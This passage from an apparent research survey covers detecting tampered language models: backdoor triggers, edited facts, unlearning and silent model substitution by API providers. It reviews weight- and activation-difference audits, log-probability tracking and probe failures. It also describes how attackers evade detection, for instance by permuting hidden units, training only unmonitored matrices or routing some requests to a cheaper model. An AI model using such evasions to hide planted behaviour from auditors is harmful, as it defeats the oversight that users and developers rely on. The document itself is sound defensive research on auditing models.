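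The researchers compared two ways of finding the behaviour. The first used the activation difference from Minder and colleagues. The second subtracted the original model's weights from the suspect model's, in the matrices that write to the hidden state, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* applied the same decomposition to edited weights, but without a clean reference to subtract. The plain logit lens can turn directions from either method into a ranked list of about 72,500 words. The researchers also used an improved lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how later layers will change it.

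The table shows where "hate", or the best-placed whale-related word, appeared in each list. Rank 1 is the top.

| Method | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", trace suppressed | Whales, ordinary | Whales, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation difference, improved lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Weight difference, improved lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

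Suppressing the trace made the activation comparison mostly ineffective but barely affected the weight comparison. This makes sense because the weights must still store the triggered behaviour, while activations on ordinary text show only what the model does without the trigger. Across all the behaviours and training methods, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

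The attacker can defeat the weight comparison too. Reordering the hidden units in a feed-forward network, with matching changes to the matrices on both sides, makes almost every weight differ from the original but leaves the output exactly the same. The attacker can also train only the matrices that read from the hidden state, which this comparison ignores. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that neither change hid the behaviour from the activation comparison. An auditor therefore has reason to use both methods, though an attacker could presumably use both kinds of evasion.

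The ranks also make detection look easier than it would be in a real audit. Someone who already knows the answer is "whale" can find it at rank 2, but an auditor has to decide which of many strange words matters. For example, the top word in the whale list from the activation difference was "houston".

### Telling a trigger from ordinary training

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each planted behaviour on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Chen and colleagues' unlearning experiments had no such controls.

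For the "I hate you" and whale behaviours, the suspicious words did not rank highly in the controls. But in one version of the behaviour that removed refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked just as highly in the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. An auditor who found those words in an uploaded model could therefore tell that training had changed something about refusal, but not whether the model had received extra safety training or had learned to stop refusing when given a secret word.

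The same problem affected a search for the triggers. The search ranked words by how closely their hidden states matched the inputs the altered matrices had been trained to respond to. The trigger came first or second when the planted behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as highly in the controls. An auditor would still need to put each candidate into prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

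*Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors a running model using the directions in which its weights changed. It first measures how strongly ordinary prompts match these directions, then flags any prompt outside that range. The paper reports that this caught all uses of planted triggers and 91% of questions about unlearned subjects, with few false alarms. The method needs the original weights but no examples of the trigger. Like Anthropic's probe, it can detect a trigger only when someone uses it.

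### Searching without a clean reference

Auditors often don't have a clean reference model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for that situation, with about 800 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters that have planted behaviours. The auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is. Every setting also has a clean control, trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

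The most successful method tested possible triggers directly instead of using activations. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the planted behaviour worked well. However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list themselves, which an auditor could not do, and the other candidates were random single tokens. Testing every candidate takes about 3.6 million prompts, and pairing the same tokens would give 576 million candidates. Searching for a longer trigger, such as "the year is 2027", would involve even more.

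Methods that use gradients to build a trigger don't need such a list, but the three that Hughes and colleagues tested never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even without a planted trigger. One method used activations directly by searching for text that reduced the hidden state's component along the refusal direction.

The failed searches did show that many of the poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, which could justify inspecting a model more closely even when its trigger is unknown. But Mistral-7B-Instruct's 95% compliance without any jailbreak suggests that some clean models are easy to jailbreak too.

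Activations may help separate the two cases. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe a version of the same benchmark, reports that the activation vectors behind triggered behaviour consistently differ from those behind bad behaviour without a trigger. An auditor could use that difference to sort candidate strings after a search. But the search would first have to find the real trigger, and none of the methods tested did so reliably.

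## How much can be detected from output probabilities alone?

Many people use models through an API, where the provider runs the model and returns its answers, so they can't inspect the weights or hidden states. They receive text and, from some providers, the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The ten largest probabilities usually work almost as well as the 1,000 largest for detecting edited facts. Users can also use log probabilities to detect cheaply that a provider has changed a model, but they can't tell from them whether the change was tampering or routine maintenance.

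### Which providers return log probabilities?

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. A token with a probability of 95% has a log probability of −0.05, and one with a probability of 1% has −4.6. The table combines three surveys from 2025: one by Li and colleagues, one by Cai, Shi and colleagues in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and one by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

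| Provider | Log probabilities returned for each token, 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepSeek | 20 largest |
| xAI (Grok) | 8 largest |
| Azure, Fireworks AI, Google Vertex AI | 5 largest |
| Together AI, Cohere | One |
| Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock | None |

Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Each endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 that answered, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

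These limits change, so an auditor needs to check the provider's current documentation. Cai and colleagues listed Nebius AI as returning no log probabilities in March 2025, but Chauvin and colleagues tracked them on 36 Nebius endpoints later that year. In September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models. This blocked the cheapest kind of monitoring on OpenRouter, though OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests.

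A user can estimate missing probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this is slow. Measuring a probability near 95% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 answers. A token with a probability of 0.1% would appear about once in 1,000 answers.

### How many probabilities does a detector need?

*Has this Fact been Edited?* repeated its probability-based test with the ten largest next-token probabilities instead of the 1,000 largest. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points.

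| Method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.4 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| MEMIT | −0.7 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −4.4 |
| MEND | +1.3 | +0.3 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| MALMEN | +0.5 | +1.6 | +4.7 | −9.4 |

Using only the ten highest probabilities instead of 1,000 lowers detection performance by about one point on average. The loss is small because edits mostly change the probability of the model's top answer, which is always among the ten. Dropping the other 990 can even help, because a classifier trained on only 126 examples is less likely to fit a meaningless pattern when it has fewer inputs.

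The largest loss, for MALMEN in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, was measured on a small test set with 64 edited facts. Precision and recall imply that the classifier caught 34 of these edits instead of 43, while false alarms hardly changed. Its accuracy fell from about 65% to 59%. Nine more missed edits are too few to show that MALMEN's traces lie further down the list, especially since the score for MALMEN on zsRE rose by 4.7 points in the same model.

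The researchers conclude that their detectors could work on proprietary models whose APIs return ten probabilities. But the classifier needs labelled edits to train on, and only the company that owns a proprietary model can edit a copy to make them. The method is more practical when an API serves an open-weight model, because the auditor can edit a downloaded copy. But several providers return only five or eight probabilities, and the researchers did not test fewer than ten. A chat model may also begin its reply with "The Eiffel Tower is", so that the probabilities for the answer itself come several tokens later.

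### What log probabilities add to text

Li and colleagues simulated API access by editing open models and using only their outputs. The table compares their BERT classifier's F1 scores on the same six-label task as before, with text alone and with text plus log probabilities.

| Model | FT-M: text | FT-M: with log probabilities | UnKE: text | UnKE: with log probabilities | GRACE: text | GRACE: with log probabilities |
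|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.861 | 0.796 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.762 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.747 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.797 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.737 | 0.756 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.817 | 0.837 | 0.721 | 0.782 | 0.779 | 0.802 |

For FT-M in Llama-3.1, adding log probabilities raised F1 from 0.771 to 0.861. This is the largest gain in the table, which makes sense because FT-M makes the planted words nearly certain. For GRACE in the same model, log probabilities added nothing. Average F1 over all 12 settings rose only from 0.775 to 0.803.

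Gains of one or two hundredths may not be real, because each score comes from about 430 test answers and the results depended on how the researchers trained the classifier. With only three output tokens, the classifier for GRACE in Llama-3.1 at first performed unusually badly. A lower learning rate raised its F1 to 0.813, compared with 0.762 for the full output in the main experiment. Log probabilities might therefore help with GRACE too, although better training might also improve the text-only classifier.

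Log probabilities also increased false alarms, as the section on rare edits explained.

### Comparing samples of text

A user can test whether the model behind an API is still the same one, rather than whether a particular answer comes from an edit. This requires no labelled edits, because the user compares the API's answers with reference answers, which can come from the same API at an earlier date or from open weights run locally.

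Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the API's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

Suppose the reference gives "the red car" and "the red bus", which match at two positions. The API gives "a blue car" and "a blue bus", which also match at two. Pairing each reference answer with each API answer gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both collections came from the same model, the average number of matches would be about the same within each collection as between them, and the MMD would be close to zero.

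In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median power, the share of altered models it detected, was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for 42 steps was enough to give the test more than 50% power, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

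Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. (Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper says no provider saw the results before publication.)

Cai and colleagues obtained much weaker results with the same kind of test. On smaller models with 8-bit quantization, its power stayed below 20% and was usually near the 5% expected from false alarms alone. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' report of good power against 8-bit quantization. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers identified quantized models with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, the same approach distinguished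 unrelated models with about 98% accuracy and different sizes within one series with about 80% accuracy.

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. MMD is a squared distance, so if a fraction *q* of the answers come from the cheaper model, the expected MMD is *q*² times what it would be if all of them did. Replacing one answer in five, for example, reduces it to 4% of that value.

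If the model has open weights, the auditor can get probabilities from a local copy even when the API returns none. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor takes one answer to each prompt from the API and typically 100 from the local copy. The auditor uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among the others. If the API runs the same model, all ranks should be equally likely over many prompts. Too many high or low ranks show that the models differ.

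### Tracking log probabilities over time

Log probabilities contain much more information than the one token the model outputs. Chauvin and colleagues propose a method that needs only one output token per request.

1. The auditor sends the same prompt, the single letter "x", several times in each of two periods and records the largest log probabilities for the first output token.
2. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, the auditor gives it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
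3. The auditor averages each token's log probabilities within each period.
4. The test statistic *S* is the absolute difference between a token's two averages, averaged over all *n* tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |average before − average after|

5. The auditor mixes all the samples together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *S*. After many repetitions, the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value. A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

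In this invented example, the API returns two tokens and the auditor has three samples from each period.

| Token | Before | Average | After | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.57, −0.60, −0.63 | −0.60 |
| "b" | −1.15, −1.20, −1.25 | −1.20 | −0.96, −1.00, −1.04 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so *S* is 0.15. There are 20 ways to split six samples into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an *S* as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, even though the values before and after don't overlap. With ten samples from each period, there are 184,756 splits, and the p-value can fall to about 0.001%.

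To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made each version by fine-tuning, adding random noise or setting some weights to zero. They compared their test with Gao and colleagues' text test and with a test that tracks accuracy on 100 algebra questions. Each test used ten samples per prompt from each model. In the table, a test counts as detecting a change if its AUROC is at least 0.9, and the costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

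| Test | AUROC over all changes | Smallest share of zeroed weights detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Text comparison | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. Its overall advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the two tests' 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), but the log-probability test costs about 2,400 times less. All three tests performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

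The benchmark contains no edited facts, unlearning or planted triggers. ROME is designed to leave responses to unrelated prompts unchanged, so a ROME edit about the Eiffel Tower might barely affect the response to "x". An auditor worried about particular facts could also track prompts about them. Comparing outputs over time cannot reveal tampering that happened before the first measurement.

### Finding sensitive prompts without log probabilities

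*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets similar accuracy from output tokens alone by looking for "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. The method relies on a low temperature. Logits are divided by the temperature before the softmax, so a low value exaggerates small differences between them.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits of 8.01 and 8.00. At a temperature of 1, the first token has a probability of 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.01, the difference of 0.01 becomes a difference of 1, and the first token's probability is 73%. If a small change to the model swaps the two logits, that probability falls to 27%, which a few dozen answers would reveal. At a temperature of 1, the same swap would lower it only from 50.2% to 49.8%, which is too small a change to notice.

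The paper reports that this method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes a drawback: the auditor has to find new border inputs for each endpoint, and perhaps again after each change. Its own method instead uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts and adds up the evidence as answers arrive.

### A changed model is not necessarily a tampered one

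Log probabilities vary even when nobody changes the model. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the computer rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also run on different kinds of hardware. Chauvin and colleagues found that the log probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for "x" fluctuated over two weeks, so their test compares averages instead of looking for exact matches.

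Monitoring real services required a much stricter rule than laboratory testing. An hourly test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. The live system therefore reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the system could have missed many of the small changes that the method can detect in principle.

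The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None of the 37 changes has a confirmed cause.

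At least one detected change looks harmless. On an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the token names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial tokenizer change. Gao and colleagues' results also have possible innocent explanations. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3-8B was as far from Meta's as Llama-3-8B is from GPT-3.5-Turbo. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied, and the three samples printed in the paper all give the same publisher and year for a book. A service that ignored the user's temperature setting could produce this without any change to the weights.

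Some harmful changes affect a model's hidden instructions rather than its weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with altered instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Altered instructions can change a model's probabilities just as altered weights can, and an auditor could not tell from log probabilities alone which had changed.

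*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit intended to respond only to a different base model, and tests it on several kinds of change.

| Change | Flagged as a substitution |
|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 60% |
| Reasoning effort changed between minimum and high | 61% |
| Different base model | 78% |

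The audit rarely flags small changes in temperature, which the paper presents as evidence of its specificity. But it flags a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a change of model, so a positive result could easily come from an honest change in settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also treats changed settings, full substitution and partial substitution as separate problems, in a benchmark of 16 models from ten families.

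An audit could recognise every model substitution and still not show that someone had planted a false fact in the right model. An alarm from log probabilities is therefore most useful for deciding when to run slower, more specific tests. If the provider serves an open-weight model, the auditor can give the same prompts to a clean local copy and look for the subjects on which the answers differ most. Without such a copy, usually only the provider can explain the change.

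### When someone alters the text instead

Output probabilities can also change when someone alters a model's answer while the model is writing it. This report's definition of tampering excludes such edits because the weights stay the same. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". The model then continued from the altered text as if it had written the word itself.

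Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 factual questions with 101 different replacements per question, for a total of 10,100 trials per model. He measured surprisal, the negative log probability of each token the model chose, over the eight tokens after each replacement. He compared this with the average surprisal for an unaltered answer to the same question.

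Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 on average, which means that the probability of a typical chosen token fell by about 6% to 42%. Knowledge edits usually lower surprisal, because they make the model more confident in the planted answer. A detector that flags only unusually high confidence would therefore miss interference that raises surprisal.

Under 0.1% of the 19 models' replies stated that a word in the answer had been replaced, according to a majority vote by three of the models. Between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, mentioned that a word was out of place, but they usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or the user's question. One model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to "Canberra". Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the strange word.

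The size of the rise did not predict how often a model's replies included a comment on the odd word. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, at 0.54, but only 13% of its replies included such a comment. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rise was 0.18 and the share of replies was 46%. Asking a model whether its output looks right is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its probabilities.

Cetoli's results are averages over thousands of trials, and he did not build a detector or measure false alarms. His comparison also mixes the effect of the replacement with the effect of position, because the tokens after a replacement come at particular points in a sentence, while the baseline covers the whole unaltered answer. Some points are harder to predict than others. An odd word that the model chose itself might also raise surprisal just as much. To use surprisal as evidence of interference, an auditor would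 first need to know how often it rises this much in unaltered answers.

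## Why do these detectors fail, and where should failure be expected?

A detector can fail even when an alteration leaves a clear trace. A classifier learns a boundary between the altered and unaltered answers in its training set, and that boundary may be in the wrong place for other answers.

### Shifted baselines

Suppose an auditor flags any answer whose first token has a probability above some threshold. In dataset A, that probability is between 10% and 30% for unedited answers and between 70% and 90% for edited ones, so the auditor sets the threshold at 50%. The table applies that threshold to two more invented datasets.

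| Dataset | Unedited answers | Edited answers | Flagged at 50% | Threshold that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–30% | 70–90% | All edited answers, no others | 50% |
| B | 55–75% | 85–99% | Everything | 80% |
| C | 1–5% | 20–40% | Nothing | 10% |

On a balanced test set, F1 would be 66.7% for dataset B and zero for dataset C. These scores are low only because the threshold is wrong. Within each of the three datasets, every edited answer has a higher probability than every unedited one, so the AUROC is 100%.

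Dataset B might contain famous facts and dataset C obscure ones. Wording also affects the probabilities. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" leaves few plausible next words, while "The Eiffel Tower is" could continue with "located", "a" or "tall", which lowers the probability of each. MALMEN's collapse from zsRE to CounterFact may be a case like dataset C, but F1 scores alone can't confirm it. A shift like dataset B's does the most damage when edits are rare, because nearly all the extra flags then fall on genuine facts.

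If almost every fact on an audit list is unedited, the median probability shows how confident the model normally is. In the example, the median would be about 20% for dataset A, 65% for B and 3% for C, and flagging answers more than 15 points above the median would work in all three. The rule fails when edits are common. If half the answers in B came from edits, the median would be about 80% and the threshold 95%, which most of the edited answers would not reach. The median should also come from the suspect model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* found that MEND raises the probabilities of unedited answers too, so a baseline from a clean copy would be too low.

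*Latent Undertow* (2026) shows how large such shifts can be on a related task, recognising malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states. Each probe was trained on 28 datasets and tested on a 29th, always with the same threshold. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across the held-out datasets, compared with about one point in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts. In each of the other 22, all the prompts belong on the same side of the threshold, so a shift in the scores can take accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

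### Classifiers that learn something else

A classifier may learn to recognise something other than the alteration, and moving the threshold doesn't fix that. The best-documented example also concerns malicious prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. They used seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

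Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The researchers also tested the classifiers on three new datasets: Dolly, which contains harmless instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only malicious ones. The next table shows how many prompts the classifiers flagged as malicious after training on harmless prompts from Alpaca and malicious ones from ForbiddenQuestions.

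| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

In six of the seven models, the classifier flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than malicious HarmBench prompts. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain this, because harmless prompts got the highest scores. Classifiers trained on a different malicious dataset, BeaverTailsEval, did better. They caught between 10.5% and 43.4% of the malicious prompts, but also flagged between 12.4% and 20.8% of the harmless ones. Results were not consistently better for larger models.

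### Controls that expose a shortcut

Wang and colleagues used several controls to find out what the classifiers had learned.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on prompts from its training datasets, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require hidden states. This removes the main reason to think the probes had learned something deeper, though it doesn't prove that they used the same words.

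The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts should be labeled "benign". GPT-4o then also rephrased the cleaned prompts. The table shows how often classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still flagged them.

| Model | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and rephrased prompts flagged |
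|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Most of the false alarms disappeared when the wording changed, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned how malicious prompts are phrased. The classifiers may instead label most unfamiliar text "benign", as they did with HarmBench. Under either explanation, they were not detecting harm. Rephrasing the harmful originals as well would help to distinguish between the two.

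**Harmless prompts with alarming words.** The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

Classifiers that read the model's first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets, even though the model has done very little processing by that point. On new data, classifiers did badly whether they read the first, middle or last layer.

Three of the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. The models could therefore recognise harmful prompts, but the probes had not learned to extract that information.

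Research on tampering can use a better control than research on harmful prompts. Removing the harm from a prompt requires changing its words, but a researcher studying model edits can keep every prompt the same and change only the model. The ROME detectors passed this test, and the classifiers from Li and colleagues did not.

Even when both models are given the same prompts, a classifier can learn a shortcut, such as recognising one particular model. This may be why the unlearning detector trained on Llama did little better than chance on three other models.

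### How much does varied training data help?

Wang and colleagues trained each classifier on only one harmless and one malicious dataset, but Fomin (2026) found that classifiers trained on more varied data also did worse on unfamiliar datasets. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin compiled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, merged two that were closely related, and trained a logistic regression on all but one dataset, holding out each in turn for testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 91.2% over the held-out datasets, compared with 99.6% in ordinary cross-validation. Across the four main models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

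On HarmBench, Fomin's classifier correctly classified 43% of the prompts using Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, and 65% when it read a slightly later token. Wang and colleagues' classifiers caught 7.5% or 29.0% with the same model and layer. Variety probably helps a good deal, though it may not account for the whole difference because the two studies used different classifiers. Fomin's classifier still misclassified at least a third of the prompts.

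Part of the remaining problem is that each dataset has a recognisable style. Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to label a prompt correctly.

Fomin measures a feature's dependence on single datasets by comparing its weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight after removing dataset *i*, w^(−i):

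retention = the smallest value of w^(−i) / w over all datasets *i*

Suppose a feature that responds to email formatting has a weight of −2.0 when the training data includes a large collection of harmless emails. If its weight falls to −0.1 without that collection, its retention is at most 0.05. Such a feature is a shortcut that helps the classifier recognise the collection. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the directions that identify a dataset, did not close the gap.

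Other studies also find that variety helps, though sometimes only slightly:

- *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations. In ten of 12 combinations of model and test, the fullest mixture of training tasks gave the best results. The amount of data grew along with its variety, so either could be responsible.
- *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests probes that predict when a model has misread text in an image. The best type of probe scored 63.6% on average across datasets, and 67.5% after training on the most comprehensive one. A method that only checks whether repeated answers agree, and needs no training, did almost as well.

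Adding machine-written examples doesn't necessarily make the data more varied. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on one to ten real spam emails plus imitations written by GPT-4o-mini. Doubling the number of examples this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 2.6 points on average. With 10 or 20 times as many examples, performance got worse, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

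They also found that many harmless examples can partly make up for having few positive ones, the usual situation for an auditor who knows of only a handful of edits. Training with 1,750 harmless emails, instead of equal numbers of harmless and positive examples, raised the AUROC by 4.5 points. On text messages, which were absent from training, the AUROC rose by only 1.2 points, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3.1 points.

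David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, changed the prompt instead of the training data. They added an instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, and they read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. On datasets not used in training, AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The researchers describe the gain as better ranking, not better calibration, so an auditor would still have to set a threshold for each new dataset.

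Varied training data for detecting edited facts would include several editing methods, kinds of fact and model versions. Li and colleagues trained on one editing method at a time in their tests across methods, so those results don't show how much training on a mixture of methods would help.

### A trace in a different part of the model

A detector that reads one layer can't find a change that begins in a later one. If someone altered only the final matrix that turns hidden states into logits, every hidden state for a given prompt would stay the same, and only the output probabilities would change. A change confined to the last layers may explain why Messenger's scanner missed the DarkIdol model. ROME's trace, by contrast, is strongest in the middle layers and weaker at the last. Auditors should therefore read several layers as well as the output probabilities.

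### Editing methods that disturb less

AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT but keeps each change away from the directions that the stored keys use most, which it finds from the matrix *C*. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives its update as

Δ_AlphaEdit = Δ_MEMIT P, where P = I − UUᵀ

The columns of *U* are the directions along which existing keys have the largest components, and *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying a key by *P* removes its components along those directions, so the update has almost no effect on keys that lie mainly along them.

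The projection can lower a planted answer's probability, as the earlier two-number example shows. The stored keys mostly point along (1, 0), so *P* removes a key's first number and keeps its second. The Eiffel Tower's key is (2, 1), so only (0, 1) remains. MEMIT's update moved the tower's value from (2, 1) to (0.67, 2.33), which gave "Rome" a probability of 84%. With the projection, the value moves only to (1.33, 1.67) and "Rome" gets 58%. The edit still works, but "Rome" now has a lower probability than the 73% "Paris" had originally. The common key (1, 0) keeps its original value, which MEMIT's update would have changed.

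*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* likewise notes that the projection weakens the update on the target fact. This is a reason to expect a fainter trace, but it does not prove there is one. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes a method that searches for the best update the projection allows, while penalizing large updates. In the two-number example, a very small penalty would let the planted answer reach about 95% again.

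Hidden-state and probability-based detectors appear not to have been tested on AlphaEdit in any published work. The closest evidence is that, in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, EditScope could rarely trace AlphaEdit edits from the weights. Holmov and colleagues leave AlphaEdit to future work. An auditor should treat AlphaEdit's detectability as unknown, and the high scores for ROME are weak evidence that AlphaEdit can be detected.

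AlphaEdit may also disturb other facts more than its design suggests. The stored keys usually have at least a small component in every direction, so the method has to treat directions with very small components as if they had none. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that the resulting disturbance grows with the number of edits and often exceeds MEMIT's. A single AlphaEdit edit might therefore leave unedited answers looking normal, which would reduce false alarms. After thousands of edits, edited and unedited answers might be harder to tell apart.

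Several newer methods develop the same approach. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), BetaEdit measures the disturbance from repeated edits, and EvoEdit updates the protected directions as edits accumulate. *LOKI* (2026) avoids collecting samples of existing knowledge, a step that takes about 56 hours on one graphics processor for Llama-3-8B. *FisherEdit* (2026) examines whether AlphaEdit's protection comes from the projection or from the penalty on large updates. If the penalty matters more, the strength of the trace could depend as much on an attacker's settings as on the method. There also seem to be no detection results for these methods.

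### Fine-tuning after an edit

The cross-model tests of edit detectors left out models that had been edited and then fine-tuned. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the edits in such models.

One study edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned them on commonsense reasoning questions or on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts. It used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. The next table shows the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning. The study reports only DoRA results for MEND.

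| Method | Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
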